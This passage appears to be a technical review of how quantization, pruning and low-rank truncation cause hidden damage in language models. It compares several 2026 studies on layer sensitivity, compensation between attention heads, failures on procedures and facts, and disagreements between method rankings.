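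Computation collapse shows up on any benchmark, so it is not hidden damage. Signal degradation is harder to notice, because the right answer is often still among the top five tokens and most other answers stay the same.

### Restoring one layer at a time

If damage came from a few layers, the obvious remedy would be to give those layers more bits. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested this on nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. They rounded every layer to 4 bits, restored one layer to 8 bits and measured its average score on 22 tasks:

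recovery = (score with layer restored − 4-bit score) / (8-bit score − 4-bit score)

Full 8-bit models scored almost the same as the originals, so a recovery of 100% means nearly all the damage is gone. Llama-3-8B scored 0.456 at 4 bits and 0.561 at 8 bits, and restoring one early layer recovered 44% of that gap.

They then restored layers together, starting with those that had helped most when restored alone. On average, they needed 20% of the layers to recover half the gap, 49% to recover three-quarters and 73% to recover nine-tenths. The damage was therefore widely spread in most of the models.

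Qwen3-8B was the exception, since restoring three layers recovered the whole gap. But its full-precision version scored 0.411, oddly below both the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B (0.442) and a 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-8B itself (0.470). Something in the test may not have suited this model, so the exception needs confirmation.

None of the three shortcuts they tried reliably identified the layers worth restoring:

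- Tasks whose attention patterns changed more did lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but this fell to 0.05 after they accounted for the model and the type of task.
- Activation patching pointed to the first and last layers as the most important for the computation. Restoring both recovered 13% or less of the gap in six of the nine models.
- Weight statistics found the right layer only in the Llama models. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues had likewise found weight error to be a poor guide in their retrieval experiments.

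A layer can be essential to the computation and still tolerate rounding well, which may be why patching was a poor guide.

Using finer scales everywhere worked better than restoring selected layers. The initial 4-bit models had only one scale for each row of weights. Adding a scale for every 128 weights costs about 0.15 bits per weight, which would otherwise pay for restoring roughly one layer of a 32-layer model:

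| Model | Recovered by restoring the best layers | Recovered by finer scales |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8% | 33.4% |

This matters less in practice than it seems, because most GPTQ and AWQ files already use groups of 128 weights. The layer-by-layer results come from round-to-nearest with one scale per row, which Hu and Ramachandran chose because it does so much damage. They didn't test where the smaller remaining damage lies in GPTQ or AWQ models.

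Zhou, Cao and colleagues did test GPTQ, and their results partly disagree with Hu and Ramachandran's. Both studies found that Llama's early layers were the most sensitive. But in Mistral, the GPTQ damage came mainly from the first few layers, while Hu and Ramachandran found that restoring the last layer helped most. In Qwen3-8B, GPTQ damage built up evenly across the layers instead of in three of them. The studies used different rounding methods, different tasks and, for Mistral, probably different versions of the model. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so a list of sensitive layers from one setup may be wrong for another.

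### How other parts compensate

Damage inside a model can also stay hidden because other parts make up for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this with unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary", and the measure is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".

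Each attention step runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weights. Retrieval heads copy the right name from earlier in the text, which raises its score. Copy-suppression heads in later steps lower the score of a name that the model is already about to predict. If the retrieval heads get weaker, the name has a lower score when it reaches the suppression heads, so they subtract less. Other heads and feed-forward steps may also contribute more.

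The full accounting is

H = D − R − B − N

D is the drop in the damaged heads' direct contribution to the margin, and H is the drop in the margin itself. R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward steps, and N is the effect of the final rescaling, which is usually small.

Suppose retrieval heads add 3 to the margin, other parts add 2 and suppression subtracts 1, for a total of 4. Compression halves the retrieval heads' contribution to 1.5. Suppression then falls to 0.3 and the other parts rise to 2.6, so the new margin is 1.5 + 2.6 − 0.3 = 3.8. The retrieval heads' contribution fell by 1.5, but the margin fell by only 0.2. The model still answers "Mary", so a benchmark would record no change. But the model now produces that answer very differently, because the retrieval heads used to supply most of the margin and now supply less than half.

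Gupta and colleagues rounded the ten strongest retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54, from about 4.3.

### Less compensation in larger models

To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues removed or weakened enough retrieval heads in each to take away about 0.8 of the margin:

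| Pythia model | Lost by retrieval heads (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other parts (B) | Final rescaling (N) | Drop in margin (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
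| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models fully compensated for the loss and ended with slightly larger margins than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 68% of the loss reached the output.

Part of the explanation is that larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 from the margin in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favour the right name too strongly in the middle layers and then correct for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because reduced suppression contributed almost nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other parts accounted for nearly all of the effect.

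Larger models still have heads that help. Stopping the 12B model's most responsive heads from adjusting increased the drop in the margin from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the net response of all its heads was small, perhaps because some changed in the opposite direction, though nobody has tested this.

Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits with better scales produced a similar pattern. In the Pythia family, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410M to 0.91 at 12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B.

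The experiment simulated damage by rounding only the chosen heads and leaving the rest of the model, including the suppression heads, at full precision. A real quantizer such as GPTQ rounds nearly everything, even the parts that would compensate for the damage. All the results come from one kind of templated sentence.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which is that compression hurts more as language models scale. It compares how much of a similar loss reaches the output across model sizes, not how large a loss compression causes. Rounding as many as 40 retrieval heads in one Pythia model and 170 in another removed less than 0.5 of the margin. Larger models usually tolerate whole-model quantization better, and Wang and colleagues found greater losses of factual recall in the smaller models of a family. These results are consistent with the experiment if compression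 damages large models less but they compensate for a smaller share of the damage.

### Intact heads that copy the wrong name

Checking that the important heads are still present doesn't show that they still work. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used the same kind of sentence with GPT-2, a small, well-studied model. They removed whole heads or neurons rather than individual weights.

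The original model preferred the right name in 94.8% of sentences. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons left all 26 heads known to take part in the task intact, but the model then preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time. One of the heads that copy the name forward now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. It still copied a name, but the damaged hidden states directed it to the wrong one. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence, so a model that no longer represents who did what may simply favour the more frequent name.

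The paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. The method section describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights, but the explanation of the results depends on the neurons with the largest weights having been removed.

On this task, the model with the higher perplexity was less damaged. The model without those neurons had a perplexity of 74.6. A model that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random had a perplexity of 140.1 but chose the right name more often, 36.4% of the time. Both would still have failed the usual test, because the original model's perplexity was 11.5.

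## Failures in use among models that pass the usual checks

Hidden damage matters to users only if it changes what a model does for them. To demonstrate this, a study must show that the same compressed model passed the usual checks and then failed at a task. Many studies report failures in compressed models, but often the models' perplexity or accuracy had already worsened so much that a careful tester would have rejected them.

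### Wrong steps in a written procedure

*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) tested whether models could follow a standard operating procedure, the numbered instructions a technician works from. Each prompt contained two made-up procedures, one to follow and one as a distraction. Each procedure had ten steps and an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition. The model had to list the exact steps in order, once for a system in maintenance mode and once for a system in normal use. For the Mistral and Llama models, 24 procedures and three random seeds gave 144 comparisons between each compressed version and its original. The Qwen test used only 12 procedures. The main measure was the number of listed steps that belonged to another procedure in the collection.

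They compared magnitude pruning with low-rank truncation, which, like the factorization Pletenev studied, replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest, and keeps only the first few:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A model passed their perplexity check if its perplexity was at most 1.15 times the original's.

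| Model and compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra wrong steps per query | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, light truncation | 1.07 | 1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B, heavier truncation | 1.20 | 2.93 | 2.15 to 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, truncation | 1.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, magnitude pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
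| Llama-3.1-8B, light truncation | 1.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heavier truncation | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, magnitude pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

The lightly truncated Mistral is a clear case of hidden failure. Its perplexity rose by only 7%, but it added almost two wrong steps to each list. The abstract claims the same for three model families, but the table doesn't support this. The Qwen model is slightly over the perplexity limit, although the paper marks it as passing, and Llama fails only when its perplexity is far over the limit. In all three families, though, truncation added wrong steps while magnitude pruning added almost none, even at equal or higher perplexity.

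Kennedy and Kennedy count a step as invented even if the model copied it from the distracting procedure, which was in the prompt. The truncated models may therefore have been mixing up the two procedures rather than making steps up, though either error would be bad for a technician relying on the output.

The other two checks were weak. The accuracy check used 513 MMLU questions, so a model scoring 60% could lose about 4 points and still be within the margin of error. The check on internal similarity compared each layer's outputs before and after compression, but on random inputs instead of text. If the numbers in x are random, independent and equally large on average, the expected squared output error is just the sum of the squared weight errors:

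average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² = ‖W − Ŵ‖²

This check therefore ignores the outlier channels in real inputs. Low-rank truncation also finds the matrix of a given rank that is closest to W, so it minimizes nearly the same quantity the check measures. Computing CKA on real text might have caught the failure.

Kennedy and Kennedy suggest that truncation does harm because its errors concentrate in a few directions. They flag a model if the eight largest directions hold more than 0.7% of the squared weight error and the total squared error exceeds 1% of the squared weights. This rule sorts all six Mistral and Llama versions correctly, but they chose the cutoffs to fit those six. Truncation and pruning also have similar shares of error in those directions, at 0.79–0.90% and 0.54–0.60%. Heavy quantization also caused about 0.1 wrong steps per query, while moderate quantization caused none. They report no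 results on this test for GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant.

### Forgotten facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They tested factual knowledge mainly with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions, which they divided into thirds by how many people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject.

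They report that mild compression turned 22–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers into wrong ones. These figures must be shares of the answers that were right before compression, although their formula divides the losses by all questions. The loss rate reaches 85–99% under the strongest compression, which would be impossible as a share of all questions because Llama originally got only 26% of them right. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found a similar share, 27%, for 4-bit GPTQ on another set of facts. Neither paper's figures count wrong answers that became right after compression.

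The mild settings raised Llama's perplexity by 19% (4-bit GPTQ), 30% (Wanda at 30% sparsity) and 39% (removing 5% of the layers), so none would have passed Kennedy and Kennedy's check. 4-bit AWQ raised it by 5.5% and would have passed, but the range of 22–35% doesn't cover AWQ.

Wu and colleagues also found that compression removed a larger share of the models' knowledge about popular subjects than about obscure ones. This was true in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 82 of 105 on a second set of questions. The differences were small with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits.

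Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found the opposite when they sorted facts by how common the answer was. They asked eight models for the capitals of countries and counted how often each country and capital appeared together in a large collection of web text. Facts whose country and capital appeared together more often survived longer under compression, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. The capital's frequency mattered even among equally common countries, but the country's frequency made little difference once the capital's was accounted for.

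They think Wu and colleagues got a different result because they sorted questions by subject and included facts that the original model didn't know. Including unknown facts can't fully explain the difference, because the loss rate covers only known facts and was also lower for obscure subjects. After 5% of Llama's layers were removed, the rate was 19% for obscure subjects and 38–40% for the others. Sorting by subject is a more promising explanation, because an obscure politician's occupation is still "politician", which is a common word and easy to guess.

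### Confidence and bias

The compressed models' median confidence was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 on the PopQA answers that had become wrong. Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the answer's token probabilities and rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. They describe these models as confident in their mistakes, but even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong half the time when its confidence is 0.5, and this group contains only wrong answers. To show that compression made overconfidence worse, they would need to compare these medians with the original model's confidence in its own wrong answers.

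In their bias results, opposite changes cancel out, as they do with flips. They used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with the stereotypical pronoun. After 3-bit quantization with a method called OmniQuant, Llama's preference for the stereotype rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 points in those with female pronouns, so the overall score hardly changed. But this model's perplexity had risen by 33%. Their most extreme example, a 53-point fall for the word "secretary", comes from a pruned model with six times the original perplexity. It is also the largest change among 40 occupations, with an interval from −78 to −14, so chance probably made it look bigger. These examples show that an average can hide changes in bias, but not that this happens in models that pass the usual checks.

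### Longer lists of possible answers

A model can keep the same first answer and become less sure of it. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) measures this with conformal prediction, which gives a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. One of its two ways of building the sets works like this:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and record the probability it gives to each right option.
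2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For a new question, include every option whose probability reaches the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. If the model gives the top three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. If compression changes these to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20 and the cutoff stays the same, the top answer doesn't change, but the set now contains all three.

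The study tested 12 models on five tasks, using 1,000 questions per task to set the cutoff and 1,000 to test it. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". These are the accuracies and average set sizes for four of the models:

| Version | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 60.7%, 2.60 | 66.3%, 2.45 | 77.6%, 1.92 | 70.4%, 2.68 |
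| RTN, W4A16 | 59.5%, 2.79 | 66.4%, 2.46 | 71.7%, 2.14 | 67.2%, 2.92 |
| AWQ, W4A16 | 59.7%, 2.80 | 67.6%, 2.53 | 75.1%, 2.14 | 69.6%, 2.68 |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | 58.8%, 2.69 | 66.4%, 2.35 | 77.8%, 1.96 | 68.3%, 2.83 |
| Wanda, 50% | 49.1%, 2.97 | 43.7%, 2.94 | 64.9%, 2.29 | 63.4%, 2.83 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 44.0%, 3.10 | 25.8%, 4.18 | 55.8%, 2.98 | 29.8%, 3.54 |

AWQ lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy by only one point but added 0.2 options to the average set. This is a modest hidden loss, and no 4-bit version in the table adds more than 0.24 options. Magnitude pruning adds many more, but accuracy also collapses.

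The study tested SmoothQuant at W8A8 only on Llama-2-7B, where the average set grew from 3.09 to 3.16 options. Most of the growth came from a summarization task, on which the sets also included the right answer more often (92.7%, up from 89.9%). Some of the extra options were therefore right answers that the sets had previously missed.

The paper also reports that uncertainty rises suddenly once pruning passes a certain point. When Llama-3.1-8B was pruned with Wanda, its average set on reading comprehension grew from 1.41 options at 40% sparsity to 2.24 at 50%. But accuracy fell from 81.1% to 61.8% at the same step, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

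The study recalculated the cutoff for every compressed model, which kept coverage near 90%. It didn't test reusing the original model's cutoff. Doing so would be like using a frozen probe, and the sets might include the right answer less often than intended.

### Languages, reasoning and safety

Von Rad and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of hidden failures at common compression settings. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed model kept. The language column is calculated from their scores on a version of MMLU in 14 languages, because their multilingual score also includes a test of social bias.

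| Model and method | Knowledge | 14 languages | Reasoning | Instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 99.8 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 99.9 | 88.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothQuant | 97.2 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 | 101.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 50% | 83.7 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 100.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 99.0 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 93.1 |
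| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SmoothQuant | 99.5 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda 50% | 90.4 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 76.7 |

After quantization with GPTQ, Llama's score on the ordinary English MMLU stayed at 61.4%, but its average over the 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%. Testing only in English would have missed this drop. Qwen lost little more than a point on the same multilingual test, so GPTQ doesn't always cause a drop this large.

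The instruction-following losses under quantization are less certain. The scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test of 300 prompts. If so, Llama failed nine more prompts after GPTQ quantization, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Across 17 combinations of model and method, it had almost no correlation with how much general performance a model kept (−0.04). The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) weren't significant, but with only 17 combinations, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to count as significant. The safety scores also need caution because von Rad and colleagues' automatic judge of harmful answers agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of the jailbreak examples.

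### Why the rankings disagree

These studies disagree about which method does the least damage. In the financial tests by Ye and colleagues, AWQ and SmoothQuant damaged Llama-3.1-8B less than GPTQ did. Von Rad and colleagues call the three methods broadly comparable, although in their results AWQ preserves reasoning better than GPTQ in Llama, and the reverse is true in Qwen. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) found in *Anosognosia in LLMs* that GPTQ did the least damage.

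Bit width explains some of the difference between the methods. SmoothQuant normally uses 8-bit weights, while AWQ and GPTQ use 4-bit weights in these comparisons. Von Rad and colleagues list Llama at 8.5 GB with SmoothQuant and 5.4 GB with AWQ or GPTQ, so a good result for SmoothQuant doesn't show that it is the better method for a given amount of memory.

Using more bits doesn't guarantee a good result either. In their tests, SmoothQuant lowered Llama's score by 2.6 points on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag, while the scores barely changed with either 4-bit method. When Ye and colleagues compressed the same model with SmoothQuant, its scores on their financial tasks fell by less than a point. Both groups used the llm-compressor software package, so the difference may come from its settings, the calibration data or the tasks.

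Izawa and colleagues' ranking depends on one model. They tested four models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are the changes in points for Gemma-3-27B:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, 8-bit | BIG-Bench Hard, 4-bit | MMLU-Pro, 8-bit | MMLU-Pro, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| AWQ | −23.1 | −22.7 | −18.8 | −25.5 |
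| RTN | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −4.9 |

AWQ is far worse than plain rounding here, and on BIG-Bench Hard it is as bad at 8 bits as at 4. Rounding error can't explain that, because it should be about 16 times smaller at 8 bits. A mistake in AWQ's rescaling is more likely, because dividing the inputs by the wrong factor would cause the same error at any bit width.

This mistake is easy to make with Gemma because its normalization steps store their multipliers as differences from 1, so a stored value of 0.5 means a multiplier of 1.5. To divide the input by 3, the software should reduce the multiplier to 0.5, which means storing −0.5. If it divides the stored value instead, the multiplier becomes 1.17. Izawa and colleagues describe the result as an incompatibility between AWQ and Gemma 3, but they didn't look for the cause. AWQ can work on Gemma models, though. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it raised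 the perplexity of the older Gemma-2-9B by only 4%.

At 4 bits, the three models other than Gemma lose an average of 1.5 points with AWQ and 1.8 with GPTQ across both tests. This reverses the ranking, but the difference is too small to mean much.

Calibration and settings also seem to matter more for GPTQ than for AWQ. Two of the studies measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text:

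| Version | Ye and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.22 | 7.13 |
| AWQ, W4A16 | 7.62 (+5.5%) | 7.52 (+5.5%) |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | 7.49 (+3.7%) | 8.45 (+18.5%) |

AWQ's result is the same in both studies, but GPTQ goes from slightly better than AWQ to much worse. Ye and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia passages of up to 2,048 tokens, while Wu and colleagues used web passages of 512. Wu and colleagues also used a symmetric grid for GPTQ but gave AWQ one that can shift to fit the weights. Any of these differences could have hurt GPTQ. The model also matters, since GPTQ was slightly ahead of AWQ on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in the same study. A ranking based on one model and one set of settings is therefore a poor guide to the ranking for other models or settings.

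### Would better tests catch these losses?

Every failure so far was found by testing a model's outputs, which suggests that a wider set of tests could catch much of the damage without looking inside the model. Wang and Bagci go further and argue that results on a few tests can predict results on the rest.

They damaged eight models in seven ways: four kinds of random damage, plus Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested 16 short-answer tasks and described the results with a simple formula:

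share of above-chance score kept ≈ exp(−n · h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is a task's fragility, fitted separately for each kind of damage. When h is 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.4 keeps 82% of its above-chance score, and one with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. Within one model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90). The order under the three compression methods was also close to that under random damage (correlation 0.875). Tasks on which the original model had small margins tended to fail sooner.

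Wang and Bagci estimated h from a compressed model's scores on four tasks, then combined it with each task's fragility under random damage to predict the model's accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11–12 points, compared with 20–21 when they assumed that every task lost the same share.

An error of 11 points is still too large for models that pass the usual checks, because they have often lost only a few points on most tasks. When compression was mild, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of losses fell to 0.55–0.65. Two preregistered tests relevant to 4-bit models also failed. Under GPTQ, the order of losses in one model was almost unrelated to the order in another (a correlation of 0.095). Tasks with long answers, such as step-by-step reasoning and coding, often didn't keep their place in the order. Reasoning is where von Rad and colleagues found some of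 the largest losses from quantization.

Wang and Bagci also criticize the way researchers compare tasks. A model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, but about 0% on questions where it has to write the answer. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings to correct for chance or to compare tasks in the same format, and in nine the difference shrank, disappeared or reversed.

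Correcting for guessing substantially changes von Rad and colleagues' results for pruning. Under Wanda, Llama kept 66% of its score on MMLU and 25% on GSM8K. Subtracting 25 points for guessing lowers the MMLU figure to 43%, which shrinks the gap by more than half. Llama's GPQA-Diamond score after pruning was 23.3%, which is no better than guessing, even though it was 70% of the original score. For 4-bit GPTQ, the correction changes almost nothing. MMLU was still intact, and about a third of the right answers on MATH-500 were still lost.

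Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models on ten benchmarks, including tests of following instructions, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and staying in character. Quantized models kept more of their abilities than pruned ones, and compression damaged knowledge about particular characters more than general exam knowledge. Compressed models failed more often on their first attempt at programming problems, but allowing 100 attempts recovered part of the loss.

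Ning and colleagues also found that compression reduced models' ability to satisfy every instruction in a prompt more than their ability to follow individual instructions. They interpret this as a loss of coordination, but we would expect it from arithmetic alone. If a model follows each of three independent instructions 90% of the time, it satisfies all three 73% of the time. If compression lowers the 90% to 85%, the model keeps 94% of its score on single instructions but only 84% of its score on whole prompts. Ning and colleagues also downloaded their AWQ and GPTQ models instead of making them, so the calibration data may differ between models.

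Public benchmarks already exist for other languages and competition mathematics, so wider testing would have caught GPTQ's losses in both. It would have caught Mistral's wrong steps only if someone had thought to test procedures. There may also be no easy substitute for choosing the right test. Wang and Bagci looked for warning signs that could be measured without correct answers, but none reliably predicted the loss across models.

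### Which studies looked inside the model

In these studies, only Izawa and colleagues compared hidden states on real prompts. Kennedy and Kennedy compared layer outputs, but on random inputs. The others measured only the models' answers or output probabilities.

Izawa and colleagues gave the same 3,000 questions to the 16-bit model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of the three was running from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. Its accuracy was at chance (33%) before the first quantized layer, nearly perfect right after it, and still above 80% in the last third of the layers. When they tried to identify the version from its output text, accuracy was below 40%.

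The classifier's success is good evidence that quantization changes hidden states, but not that it damages them. 8-bit GPTQ changed the benchmark scores by no more than half a point, so the change the classifier detected at 8 bits was mostly harmless. The change also depends on the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues trained a small adapter that let a model report its own bit width correctly, but it failed on quantization methods it wasn't trained on, and even on GPTQ with a different group size.

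A failure in the output doesn't show where the damage is. Mistral's wrong steps could come from hidden states that no longer separate the two procedures, or from a later layer that copies from the wrong one even though the hidden states are fine. One test would be to copy the original model's hidden states for the procedures into the truncated model, as Zhou, Cao and colleagues did for forgotten facts. If the wrong steps disappeared, the damage would lie at or before the layer that received the copied states. Kennedy and Kennedy didn't try this.
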